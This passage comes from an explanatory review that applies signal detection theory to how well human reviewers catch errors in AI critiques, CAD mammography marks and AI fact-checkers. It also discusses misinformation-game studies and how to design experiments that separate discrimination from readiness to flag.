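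The method's main difficulty is working out the ideal decision-maker's score. In the constructed example, it follows from the two bell curves. For a real program or essay, researchers would need to know how much evidence of its flaws the text contains, which they can usually only estimate.

### Treating the AI's mistake as the signal

Langer and colleagues treat an AI's error as the signal. They count unfair outputs as errors as well as inaccurate ones, though researchers must first choose a standard of fairness to identify the unfair ones. When an AI has written the work and nobody provides critiques, their approach gives the ordinary d′. An AI critic adds a second source of error, so researchers can also measure how well the reviewer detects the critic's mistakes.

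In the example, the critic is wrong on 600 items and right on 1,400. A hit now means the reviewer's final verdict differs from the critic's when the critic is wrong, and a false alarm means it differs when the critic is right.

| | Overrides a wrong critic | Overrides a right critic | d′ for the critic's errors | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0.00 |
| Reviewer B | 33% | 14% | 0.63 | 0.77 |
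| Best user | 41% | 9% | 1.10 | 0.77 |

B is exactly as reluctant as the best user to overrule the critic, but much worse at knowing when to do so. This measure doesn't require first answers, so researchers can use it when critiques are visible from the start. They cannot use it to tell whether a reviewer makes good use of the critic, because A ignores the critic and still scores almost as high as the best user. For that they need the ordinary d′ for flawed and sound items, which is 1.06 for A and 1.40 for the best user.

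A low d′ for the critic's errors can have several causes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) points out that overseers must first be able to notice the relevant evidence, and that a poor interface, too little time, or gaps in attention or training can prevent this. Reviewer B might be complacent, or the screen might show the critique prominently and hide the work behind it.

A reviewer can also reach the right verdict on an item for the wrong reason. For example, a critic might invent a bug in a program that has a different, real bug. A reviewer who accepts the invented bug will correctly judge the program flawed, so the decision counts as a hit and as a success on every measure in this section. Detecting this kind of over-reliance requires checking each critique as well as each item.

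## What happens when the AI help is wrong or silent?

An average over all items can hide the harm an aid does when it is wrong or silent, because good advice on most items makes up for it. Some researchers have therefore separated items where the aid was right from items where it was wrong. A few chose or planted extra mistakes to have enough to study.

### Cancers that the software did not mark

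Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, set out to estimate how often people fail when CAD fails. They showed 20 British readers 60 mammograms with the software's marks. Thirty of the mammograms were from women with cancer. The software had marked the cancer correctly on ten of these, marked only the wrong places on 11, and marked nothing on nine. The readers caught 52% of the cancers. To find out whether the images were hard to read, the team showed them without CAD to 19 other readers, who caught 68%.

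| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, cancers marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| Hit rate, cancers marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Hit rate, cancers with no mark | 21% | 46% |
| False-alarm rate, healthy mammograms with marks | 8% | 13% |
| False-alarm rate, healthy mammograms with no mark | 6% | 12% |

The largest gap was on cancers with no mark. For mammograms without marks, these rates give a d′ of 1.07 without CAD and 0.75 with it, while c rises from 0.64 to 1.18. The fall in d′ could be chance, but the criterion clearly became stricter. Readers with CAD seem to have taken the absence of marks as a sign of health, which also halved their false alarms on those mammograms. Under the contingent-criterion model, readers should make this kind of adjustment, although the official rules for CAD forbid it. Alberdi and colleagues point out that it can be rational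 when the software also marks many healthy mammograms.

The missing marks probably explain only part of the gap. The team had not planned the second group, so it could not assign readers at random. Twelve of the 20 readers with CAD were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without. The readers with CAD also caught fewer of the correctly marked cancers, even though the marks should have helped. If they were simply stricter readers, that alone would have lowered the hit rate on unmarked cancers from 46% to about 31%. The missing marks would then explain about ten of the 25 percentage points.

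The readers with CAD had all used the same software in an earlier trial, where it missed about 30% of cancers, but in this trial it missed two-thirds. Of the ten who filled in a questionnaire afterwards, four thought it had missed the same share as before. Five found the marks more useful than before because fewer of them were distracting. People cannot adjust how much they rely on an aid if they don't notice that it has become worse.

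In *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, readers used CAD on a larger set of images, 315 mammograms with cancer and 861 without. Their recall decisions were again strongly related to the marks, whether or not the woman had cancer. Among women without cancer, larger marks were associated with more recalls. This does not prove that the marks influenced the readers, since tissue that the software marks may also look suspicious to people.

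A reader can miss an unmarked cancer by never looking at it, or by looking at it and dismissing it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) describes how eye tracking separates such errors into three types. In a search error, the eyes never land on the target. In a recognition error, they rest on it for less than about half a second. In a decision error, the person examines the target for longer and still does not report it. Older studies of radiologists found the three about equally common. Alberdi's team did not track eye movements but suspected that readers had cut their search short, or had seen something odd and decided it was harmless because the software had not marked it.

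Eye tracking also shows how much a reader can overlook while searching for something else. Wolfe's laboratory put a picture of a gorilla into chest scans that 24 radiologists were searching for lung nodules, and only four reported it. Wolfe adds that finding one target makes people less likely to report a second. A reviewer who has just confirmed a flaw that an AI critique pointed out may likewise miss others, which would fit Tufano's finding that developers overlooked most of the issues ChatGPT had missed.

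### When flaws are rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe recounts an experiment with Evans and Birdwell in which radiologists read 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, as a test. Over many months, the researchers also slipped the same mammograms into the hospital's ordinary work, where cancer is rare. During ordinary work, the radiologists missed 30% of these cancers, more than twice the share they missed in the test, and raised somewhat fewer false alarms. People without medical training showed the same pattern when they searched cluttered images for tools that appeared in 2% of images instead of 50%.

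More misses together with fewer false alarms suggest a stricter criterion, which Wolfe considers an important but partial explanation. When flaws are rare, the formula for the best criterion gives a stricter one, so being stricter is not a mistake in itself. But Wolfe is concerned that the harm from extra missed cancers easily exceeds the benefit of fewer unnecessary recalls. The rarity of cancer might account for half of the misses in screening. Most of the remedies that Wolfe's group tried in the laboratory failed, but a short burst of practice with many targets and full feedback helped when it came just before people searched for rare targets.

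Rarity also changes how much a prompt is worth. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, trained students to find cancers that the researchers had pasted into real mammograms. A red box marked the right place on 60% of images with cancer and a wrong place on 20%, and the other 20% had no box. A quarter of the healthy images also had a box. In one experiment half of the images showed cancer, and in another only a tenth did. The design implies the following:

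| | Half of images show cancer | A tenth of images show cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes that contain a cancer | 57% | 20% |
| Images without a box that show cancer | 21% | 3% |

So when cancer is rare, a box from the same software is much weaker evidence of cancer, and the absence of a box is much more reassuring. If 5 in 1,000 images showed cancer, as in the main American studies of CAD, only about 1% of the boxes would contain a cancer. Similarly, if an AI critic objected to a quarter of sound work in a workplace where serious flaws are rare, most of its objections would be false alarms.

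In all of Kunar and Watson's experiments, people missed the fewest cancers when the box was in the right place, and raised more false alarms on healthy images with a box than on those without one. In one experiment, people who had noticed a cancer were also more likely to call it harmless when the box was somewhere else. This supports the suspicion that readers reinterpret what they see to fit the box.

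Everyone in these experiments saw marks, so the results do not show whether wrong marks are worse than no marks. Kunar and Watson cite two earlier studies that made this comparison, one by Kunar and colleagues and the other an eye-tracking study of rare cancers by Drew and colleagues. Both found that people missed more cancers when the marks were wrong than when they never had CAD.

### Wrong answers from an AI

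Recchia and colleagues had 192 participants answer questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language, before and after questioning a language model. Their accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 69% after it, or to 73% for those who had first read arguments for both answers. The model was right 75% of the time, so the group without the arguments did significantly worse than if they had just copied its answers.

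Each participant received one question that the model had answered wrongly. Their final answer was right on 72 of these 192 questions (38%). Their overall accuracy implies that they rejected about 18% of the model's right answers. Treating the model's mistake as the signal, as Langer and colleagues propose, gives a d′ of 0.61.

Even that result may overstate how well participants did on their own. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model supported the correct answer at some point, so the participant only had to agree. In another 40, participants got the model to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. In a second experiment, people who checked GPT-4's long answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

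Experts did better when they had something to check. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to score 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten aspects of quality. The experts then saw an AI's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed with each, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong but didn't tell them about the changes.

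Across 26 planted errors, the experts disagreed with the altered score 44% of the time. They disagreed with 10% of the AI's correct scores, which gives a d′ of 1.13 for spotting its errors. They caught 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. They caught undeserved praise somewhat more often (51%) than undeserved criticism (40%), though there were too few planted errors to be sure of the difference. The lower figure is more relevant here because an AI critique that invents a flaw is undeserved criticism.

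AI helped the law students who checked debt-collection cases more than it hurt them. Worledge and colleagues found that accuracy on the average legal requirement rose by 5.3 percentage points and review time fell by a quarter. Students improved on both serious and minor defects. For defects that should have blocked a judgment, the hit rate rose from 73% to 82% and the false-alarm rate fell from 18% to 9%, raising d′ from 1.53 to 2.26. For errors in the amount of money requested, the hit rate rose from 61% to 94%, while the false-alarm rate rose only from 7% to 9%. These figures are based on only 11 and 18 defects, respectively.

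Students with the AI were also one to three percentage points more accurate than the AI alone on six of the seven requirements, though these differences were not statistically significant. Still, students could not have exceeded the AI's accuracy by merely copying its verdicts. The AI also corrected students more often than they over-relied on it.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from how often the aid was wrong. Suppose an aid's verdict raises a reviewer's accuracy by 15 percentage points where it is right and lowers it by 15 where it is wrong. An aid that is right on 90% of items then raises overall accuracy by 12 points, and one that is right on 60% raises it by 3. An aid that is right on only a third, as on the cancers that Alberdi's team chose, lowers it by 5, even though the reviewer behaves the same way. Worledge's AI was right on 87% to 98% of cases, depending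 on the requirement, so students had little wrong advice to follow.

The reviewer's own accuracy matters as well. Recchia and colleagues summarise a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, though in studies from 2022 and 2023 there was no clear average loss or gain. The combination usually beat both when people were better than the AI, and usually fell short of the AI when the AI was better. This pattern fits Recchia's participants, who started well below the model and did not reach its level, but not the law students.

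One likely reason is that the students could check the AI's claims. The software linked each quotation to its page in the case file after a separate step confirmed that the words appeared there. The largest gains came on requirements that otherwise meant searching many pages for one fact. For example, students made 62% fewer errors about the balance of the debt and 47% fewer about the date of the last payment. Their errors fell by only 5% when they compared the amounts in two documents, which required much less searching.

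Recchia's participants could only question the model again, and most knew too little about the subject to judge its replies. Dong's team kept only planted errors that an expert could recognise from the video alone, so it is hard to say how much of the experts' better performance came from expertise and how much from having checkable errors.

Experts miss errors too. All the video experts accepted a lesson on cell division that placed DNA copying at the wrong stage. The AI detected the mistake, and one expert admitted to not knowing enough biology to judge. Alberdi's professional readers also missed more cancers when the software had not marked them. Kunar and Watson cite a study in which more experienced mammogram readers relied less on the marks, but relying less on an aid helps only if the reader is more often right when the two disagree.

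### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared nine kinds of help with no help in a fact-checking experiment. Their AI fact-checker correctly judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models, and people correctly judged 75.1%. The main comparison used only the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident. The AI was right on 60.5% of these, and the combined judgement of several people was right on 71.3%.

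Each person received one kind of help. The kinds differed in which of the fact-checker's web searches, selected quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence they included. One group saw two full outputs with arguments for opposite verdicts.

| What people saw | Effect where the AI was right | Effect where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
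| Search results and quotations | More accurate | No clear change |
| Quotations and reasoning, no verdict | More accurate | No clear change |
| Verdict only | More accurate | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict, with or without confidence | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Two opposing outputs | No clear change | No clear change |

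Only search results with quotations significantly improved overall accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. Where the AI was right, people's accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3%. Where it was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help. People with the quotations never saw the AI's verdicts, but they agreed more often with the right ones and no more often with the wrong ones. Their sensitivity to the AI's errors (d′) rose from 0.85 to 1.18.

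People who saw the quotations, reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the AI was right, but their overall accuracy was not clearly better than without help. If their overall accuracy stayed at 69.3%, their accuracy when the AI was wrong must have dropped to about 44%. Their ability to detect its errors (d′) would then be about 0.93, hardly above the unaided level, while their bias toward agreeing with it (c) would have risen from 0.13 to about 0.62. On these figures, the fuller explanation mainly made people more willing to side with the AI.

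When the AI fact-checker gives a wrong verdict, it may still have found the right source and misread it, so a person could use that source to reach the correct answer. Jain and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. The advantage of showing evidence alone may therefore depend on whether the AI searches well, and may disappear if it selects misleading quotations.

The benefit also disappeared with practice. When the team repeated the comparison with people from the same pool, who were now more experienced, unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the difficult sentences, quotations no longer helped, and showing the reasoning, verdict and confidence now made people significantly less accurate than no help. Help that looks useful in an experiment with beginners can therefore make the same people less accurate later.

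Jain's team also let the AI decide wherever it was confident and asked people about the rest, without showing them the AI's verdict. The AI alone was 87.7% accurate. Overall accuracy rose to 89.3% when unaided people judged the difficult sentences, and to 91.3% when people had quotations to help them. Practice may explain some of the difference between unaided and assisted people, because the team collected the assisted ratings later. In the final round, more experienced people reached 90.3% with no help.

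### Arguments for both sides

Showing people the opposite case might keep them from giving too much weight to an AI's answer. In Jain's experiment, showing two opposing outputs avoided the harm caused by a single full output, but it also removed the benefit. Jain and colleagues suggest that people may have ignored the opposing outputs.

In Recchia's study, participants who had read arguments for both answers moved less towards the model's answer after the conversation. The reduction was similar whether the model was right or wrong, so on this measure the arguments made people trust the model less without making them better at spotting its mistakes.

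The accuracy results are more hopeful, since the arguments helped on questions the model had got wrong. If those questions account for the whole four-point difference in overall accuracy, people rejected about 46% of the model's wrong answers with the arguments and 30% without, and rejected its right answers equally often in both groups. The arguments would then have helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. But the overall difference could be due to chance, and the group with arguments assigned less accurate probabilities to their final answers.

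### Judging before seeing the AI

Dong's experts scored every video before seeing the AI's scores, and they seldom changed their minds afterwards. They revised 21% of their scores where the researchers had planted an error in the AI's score and 17% where the AI was correct. Only about one in six of the revisions on planted errors moved towards the false score. Scoring first seems to have protected the experts from bad advice, but also kept them from using much of the good advice.

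Their scores did get closer to the reference scores, and the average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points. However, one researcher had set the reference scores after reading the AI's comments. The improvement was only 0.05 to 0.10 points when measured against the experts' own first scores, pooled in various ways. No group scored the videos twice without AI, so a second look could explain some of the improvement.

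Committing to an answer first protects people less when they have little confidence in it. Recchia's participants also answered each question and said how sure they were before they spoke to the model. They still moved strongly towards its answer, including when it was wrong. The breast specialists in South Korea's AI-STREAM study also decided first, but they made good use of the software's marks. They could inspect the marked spot and judge it for themselves.

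Whether AI help appears before or after people look for themselves may matter most for what they search. Kunar and Watson report that in an earlier experiment by Kunar, people missed fewer cancers when the marks appeared after they had examined the image than when the marks were there from the start. This is consistent with early marks cutting the search short. Showing critiques late could likewise help reviewers find flaws the critic missed, but it would not by itself make them better at recognising flaws the critic invented.

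### Warnings and forced reflection

In Kunar and Watson's first experiment, one group read that CAD greatly helps people find cancers, and another read a mild warning that it was likely to make them miss a cancer if they used it incorrectly. Both groups made the same kinds of errors equally often.

In the second experiment, the researchers told one group to use the marks and warned the other that the marks were often wrong and should be ignored. The warned group missed fewer cancers when the mark was in the wrong place and raised fewer false alarms on healthy images with a mark. They did not miss significantly more cancers when the mark was right. On images with wrong marks, their sensitivity (d′) was higher, while their response criterion (c) was about the same. So they were better at telling right marks from wrong ones, and did not simply reject more of both.

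The comparison group had been told to follow the marks, so this result might come as much from encouraging that group as from warning the other. When only a tenth of the images showed cancer, the warning still reduced false alarms but no longer reduced misses, and people became stricter overall about calling an image cancerous. Cancer is much rarer still in screening, so a warning there might not help people find the cancers that the software fails to mark.

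Another approach makes people answer questions about the AI's work before they can accept it. Earlier, Buçinca and colleagues found that such "cognitive forcing" reduced over-reliance, though the methods that worked best were also the most frustrating. Ghosh and colleagues tested it on 214 people who reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the five plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to say what would happen if an important step failed or changed. A third did both, and a control group did neither.

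The group that identified assumptions had the lowest rates of missed errors and of wrongly rejected sound plans, which would mean it was better at telling flawed plans from sound ones. But no group given forcing questions did significantly better than the control group on either rate. The only significant difference in missed errors was between the assumptions group and the "what if" group, which missed the most errors. Participants still considered the "what if" questions more helpful.

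A further analysis, which allowed for differences between participants and tasks, contradicts these results. It shows that people who identified assumptions had less than half the control group's odds of being accurate. It also shows participants being more accurate on plans with errors, although the raw figures show the opposite. Accidentally counting inaccurate answers as accurate would explain both reversals. If that happened, people who identified assumptions were significantly more accurate than those given no forcing question, rather than significantly less accurate as published.

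## How can a study tell better discrimination from more flagging?

Most experiments on AI critiques have lacked something needed to separate discrimination from readiness to flag, such as items without flaws or a suitable control group. Research on games that teach people to spot fake news has had the same problem, and psychologists who applied signal detection theory to many of those experiments have reached opposite conclusions.

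### Do misinformation games teach discrimination or distrust?

Bad News is an online game, lasting about 15 minutes, in which the player poses as a producer of fake news and practises six techniques, such as impersonating people and spreading conspiracy theories. Researchers usually asked players to rate the reliability of news items from 1 to 7 before and after the game. Players rated fake items as less reliable afterwards, and the researchers concluded that the game helped people spot misinformation. Some researchers also collected ratings of true items but left them out of the main analysis or didn't report them.

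*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed five papers on the game Bad News and a similar one. Among people who played either game, the area under the ROC curve rose by 0.17 standard deviations, a significant improvement. But it also rose by 0.09 in control groups that played Tetris or nothing, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Readiness to call any news fake rose by 0.57 standard deviations among players and 0.16 in the control groups, a significant difference, which suggests that the games taught distrust.

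Without the control groups, the 0.17 would have looked like a success. But the comparison is imprecise, because the published test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.22 to 0.38 for the games' effect on discrimination. A useful improvement therefore remains possible.

Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, analysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people and reached the opposite conclusion. They found that games and videos both improved discrimination without making people more distrustful in general. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, finds this fairly persuasive but points out that all the data came from one extended research group. If the group's fake items were unrealistically obvious, for example, adding more of its experiments would not correct the problem.

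The choice of items could explain some of the disagreement. The first large test of Bad News used three fake items and only two true ones. The true items came from major news events, and players already rated them close to the top of the scale, so the test could not measure the game's effect on discrimination accurately. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* describes how a general rise in distrust can look like a benefit if people start out believing the fake items and doubting the true ones.

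A study of 1,002 people in India found an unusually large improvement of 0.45 standard deviations after they played the Bad News game, but everyone rated one set of headlines before the game and a different set after it. The second set may just have been easier. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, repeated the test with 150 Indian participants and reversed the order of the sets for half of them. Discrimination did not change significantly. It also did not improve among people who saw the original order, so easier headlines may not be the whole explanation. Each set still had only two true headlines, and there was no control group.

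### Items, critiques and reviewers

A study of AI critiques needs plenty of both flawed and sound items of the same kind, so that reviewers can't tell them apart by subject or style. It can, for example, pair a correct answer with a flawed answer to the same question and show each reviewer only one of the two.

*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) used matched pairs to test a 30-minute lesson on recognising AI-generated images. Some of the 32 analysts judged one set of images before the lesson and a second set after it, and the others did the reverse. Overall accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from 72%. Accuracy on real photographs rose by 14 points, so false alarms fell, and the overall figure implies a gain of about 4 points on AI-generated images. Earlier training on faces, by contrast, had raised both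 hits and false alarms. A change of criterion cannot improve accuracy on both real and AI-generated images, so the analysts seem to have discriminated better. But all of them took the lesson, so practice could account for some of the gain.

A study of critiques can randomize whether a critique is available for each reviewer and item. Every item is then reviewed both with and without critiques, and every reviewer works under both conditions, so neither condition gets most of the harder items or better reviewers. Radiologists in the PRAIM study chose when to use AI, which made the comparison between readings with and without it harder to interpret. Reviewers also need to know whether the critic was switched off or ran and found nothing, because only the second is evidence that the work is sound.

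When each reviewer judges a random subset of items with critiques and the rest without, the critiques may also affect judgments of the items without them, because reviewers may learn what to look for or become more suspicious. If this seems likely, researchers should assign each reviewer to one condition throughout, although they will need more reviewers.

The researchers should also record what the critic did on each item, including whether its objection was right. They can then compare reviewers who had critiques with unaided reviewers on exactly the same items:

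| Item | What the critic did | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed | Named the real flaw | Whether reviewers recognise a correct objection |
| Flawed | Named only an invented flaw | Whether they are distracted from the real one |
| Flawed | Found nothing | Whether they search less thoroughly |
| Sound | Named an invented flaw | Whether they accept a false objection |
| Sound | Found nothing | Whether they raise fewer false alarms |

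The comparison needs unaided reviewers because flaws that the critic misses are probably harder for people too. If the critic is good, some rows will also have few items. If it misses 10% of flaws, 640 judgements of flawed items include only 64 on the flaws it missed, and a hit rate of 50% on those would have a margin of error of 12 percentage points. Researchers can add items on which the critic failed, then weight the results to match how often it normally fails.

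Making about half of the items flawed is most practical, but reviewers tend to flag less readily when flaws are rare. A smaller second experiment with a realistic share of flaws would show how readily they flag in ordinary work. The mix of items may also change how well an intervention works. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* cites evidence that the game raised trust in true items when half the items were true, but not when most were false.

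### Making reviewers more suspicious on purpose

A group without critiques shows what reviewers do unaided, but not what they would do if they were merely more suspicious. A second control group can be told to flag anything that seems at all doubtful. Suppose the results were:

| Group | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critiques | 60% | 20% | 1.09 |
| No critiques, told to be more suspicious | 73% | 31% | 1.11 |
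| AI critiques | 80% | 31% | 1.34 |

The instruction alone accounts for 13 of the 20 extra hits per 100 flawed items, and the critiques account for the other 7. Because the last two groups have the same false-alarm rate, researchers can compare their hit rates directly, without assuming anything about the shape of the evidence curves. In practice the false-alarm rates won't match this closely, so it helps to give separate groups instructions of two or three different strengths and draw a curve through the results.

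A third control group can receive empty critiques, which look like criticism but contain no information about the particular item, such as "There may be an error in the reasoning, so check each step carefully." If these raise hits and false alarms as much as real critiques do, the specific objections add nothing. If empty critiques improve discrimination, perhaps by making people read more carefully, only the additional gain from real critiques comes from their content. Seabrooke and colleagues similarly recommend replacing the Tetris control for Bad News with a game that uses the same material but doesn't train people to spot fake news, because Tetris differs from Bad News in too many ways.

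These controls can't show whether reviewers demand less evidence or whether all the work now looks worse to them. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham point out that either one would change measures of criterion.

Reviewers may also prefer one answer for reasons unrelated to the work. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked AI models whether using a tool in a given situation would be wise, then whether it would be a mistake. Most of the 16 models were reluctant to approve using the tool, but for four of them this was mainly a preference for answering "no". Researchers could similarly ask some human reviewers whether an item contains a flaw and others whether it is acceptable.

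### Saying where the flaw is

A reviewer who flags flawed work for the wrong reason still gets credit for a correct verdict. *FindTheFlaws* notes that research on AI oversight has mostly measured whether judges reach the right verdict, and far less often whether they find the real problem. Its collection includes 191 correct and 191 flawed solutions to difficult science questions, and identifies the first error in each flawed one. Other parts cover medicine, mathematics, law, programming and Lojban.

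People and AI models often reach the right verdict without the right reason. In one test, AI models and human experts examined arguments that reached the right conclusion about whether a program was correct, but contained mistakes. The best model identified the mistake 40% of the time and the experts 26%. *FindTheFlaws* cautions that the low agreement among experts may partly reflect ambiguity in the task.

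Reviewers in a study of critiques should mark the faulty passage and explain what is wrong with it. Researchers can then plot two curves against the false-alarm rate, one for the share of flawed items that reviewers flagged and one for the share in which they found the real flaw. A reviewer who flags everything but finds no real flaws would reach the top of the first curve and stay at the bottom of the second.

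A study that compares reviewers' explanations with the recorded error should allow for some mismatch. *FindTheFlaws* gave OpenAI's o3 both the correct and the flawed solution to each science question and asked it to describe the first error. Its description matched the expert's only 79% of the time. An AI model judged the matches, which could introduce bias. Having people judge them without knowing whether the reviewer had seen a critique would be safer.

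### Who decides that an item is sound?

One error is enough to show that an item is flawed, but an item is sound only if it contains no errors. Planting a flaw in half of the items doesn't make the other half sound, because those items may already contain errors.

Selvam and Ghosh (2026) ran into this problem in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, which tested AI models as judges. They changed a fact in some source passages and had models answer questions from the altered text. The same or other models then checked the answers against the original passages. When a judge objected to an answer that had not repeated the altered fact, the objection looked like a false alarm. People examined 25 of these cases and found no genuine false alarms. In each case, the answer contained another error, the label was wrong, or the case was unclear.

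A study can miss much of the benefit of good critiques if some of the items it labels "sound" contain errors. Suppose critiques raise the hit rate from 60% to 75% and leave the false-alarm rate on truly sound items at 20%, so the true gain in d′ is 0.42. But 10% of the "sound" items contain an error that the experts overlooked. Unaided reviewers flag 20% of these items, and reviewers with critiques flag 80%. The study counts these correct flags as false alarms, so the measured false-alarm rate rises from 20% to 26%, and the measured gain in d′ is only 0.22.

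A single expert is often not enough to prevent this. On the medical solutions in *FindTheFlaws*, one clinician correctly identified 34% of the errors, while the best AI model identified 80%. Several clinicians had set the reference answers. Experts considered 222 of the 319 medical items and 120 of the 192 Lojban items unambiguous and ready to use, and the collection marks these items. Leaving out disputed items gives cleaner results, but it may remove the hard cases in which critiques would help or mislead people most.

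A better approach is to have several experts examine each item independently and sort the items into flawed, sound and disputed. The main analysis can use only the flawed and sound items. Researchers can then repeat it twice, counting the disputed items first as flawed and then as sound, to see whether the conclusion changes.

Experts should also recheck the labels after the experiment, because reviewers or the critic may have found something the experts missed. They should recheck a random sample of the items nobody flagged as well as those that someone did. If they recheck only the items the critic flagged, they will correct labels only where the correction favours the critic.

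### Why one pair of rates can mislead

Even with perfect labels, a single hit rate and false-alarm rate give a reliable d′ only if the evidence varies equally among flawed and sound items. It may not. Flawed items might vary more, for example, if some errors are glaring and others nearly invisible. The table shows three reviewers who start to flag more readily, with no change in how well they can tell flawed items from sound ones:

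| Spread of the evidence from flawed items, relative to sound ones | H when F is 10% | d′ | H when F is 30% | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as wide | 56% | 1.43 | 74% | 1.18 |
| Equal | 47% | 1.20 | 75% | 1.20 |
| 0.7 times as wide | 34% | 0.88 | 75% | 1.20 |

In the top row, the reviewer seems to have become worse at discriminating. In the bottom row, d′ rises by 0.32, so a researcher could easily conclude that critiques improved discrimination when they did not.

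Confidence ratings help to prevent this mistake. Reviewers can rate each item from 1 (certainly sound) to 6 (certainly flawed), and researchers can calculate H and F for every possible cut-off on that scale. The reviewer in the top row might produce these results:

| Ratings counted as a flag | H | F | z(H) | z(F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 only | 46% | 5% | −0.10 | −1.64 |
| 5 or 6 | 56% | 10% | 0.15 | −1.28 |
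| 4 to 6 | 74% | 30% | 0.65 | −0.52 |
| 3 to 6 | 84% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 to 6 | 93% | 75% | 1.45 | 0.67 |

If the two spreads were equal, z(H) would rise by the same amount as z(F) from row to row. Here it rises only two-thirds as fast, which shows that the flawed curve is 1.5 times as wide as the sound one. With s for this slope, a measure that allows for the difference is

dₐ = √(2 ÷ (1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

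It gives 1.18 for every row of the table. When s is 1, it is the same as d′.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham made no assumptions about the curves. They joined the plotted points with straight lines and measured the area underneath. This slightly underestimates discrimination, because the true curve lies above the lines. The five points above give an area of 0.79, compared with 0.80 under the smooth curve. The second point alone would give 0.73, so the method needs well-spaced ratings.

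Confidence ratings are useful only if they vary with the evidence. In the restaurant experiment by Chen and colleagues, the AI model that raised the most false alarms reported an average confidence of 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one. Another model's confidence was 15.7 points lower when it made this kind of error. Researchers should run a small trial to check that reviewers use the whole scale.

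### When reviewers differ from one another

Pooling reviewers' judgements before calculating d′ can also produce a false improvement. Suppose one reviewer flags 98% of flawed items and 50% of sound ones, while another flags 50% and 2%. Each has a d′ of about 2, but their average rates, 74% and 26%, give a d′ of about 1.3. If critiques lead both reviewers to flag 84% of flawed items and 16% of sound ones, the pooled d′ rises to about 2 because they now use the same criterion, although neither discriminates better than before.

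A regression model can allow for differences between reviewers and between items:

z(chance of flagging) = a + b × flawed + e × critique + g × flawed × critique + reviewer + item

Here "flawed" is +½ for a flawed item and −½ for a sound one, and "critique" is 1 if the reviewer has critiques and 0 otherwise. The last two terms let some reviewers flag more than others and some items get flagged more than others. Without critiques, d′ is b and the criterion is −a. With critiques, d′ changes by g and the criterion changes by −e, so the model estimates the two effects separately. The model should also let discrimination and the benefit of critiques vary between reviewers and items.

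Ignoring repeated items makes results look far too certain. Chen and colleagues analysed 4,551 judgements, but these covered only 19 restaurant requests. Naming the restaurant on each piece of evidence multiplied the odds of wrongly rejecting a correct recommendation by 0.34. Their confidence interval, which allows for the repeated requests, runs from 0.17 to 0.67. Treating every judgement as independent would have narrowed it to about 0.3 to 0.4.

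Selvam and Ghosh used another method that makes fewer assumptions. They drew whole questions at random, each with all its answers and judgements, recalculated the result, and repeated this 10,000 times. The spread of the results showed how much the conclusion depended on which questions they happened to use.

### What a hit rate of 100% hides

The restaurant experiment by Chen and colleagues has many of the features a study of critiques needs, including a sound and a flawed recommendation for every request. The researchers also recorded reasons, and 98% of the rejections of flawed recommendations named the requirement that was actually broken, such as the budget.

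When the evidence did not name the restaurant, a detailed account of how an AI had reached the recommendation changed the five models' combined results as follows:

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No account | 98.6% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Detailed account | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |

Chen and colleagues concluded that the account had shifted the criterion but left discrimination much the same. They are probably right, but a hit rate this high makes it hard to be sure.

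The formula for d′ fails when a rate is 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. Like many researchers, Chen and colleagues therefore added 0.5 to the number of hits and of false alarms, and 1 to the number of items of each kind. The models caught all 285 flawed recommendations that came with a detailed account, so the corrected hit rate was 285.5 ÷ 286, or 99.8%. The same correction would have given a d′ of 2.13 if they had caught 57 out of 57, and 3.32 if they had caught 2,850 out of 2,850. When the raw hit rate is 100%, d′ depends heavily on the number of judgements, so groups with different numbers of items can appear to differ in ability when they do not.

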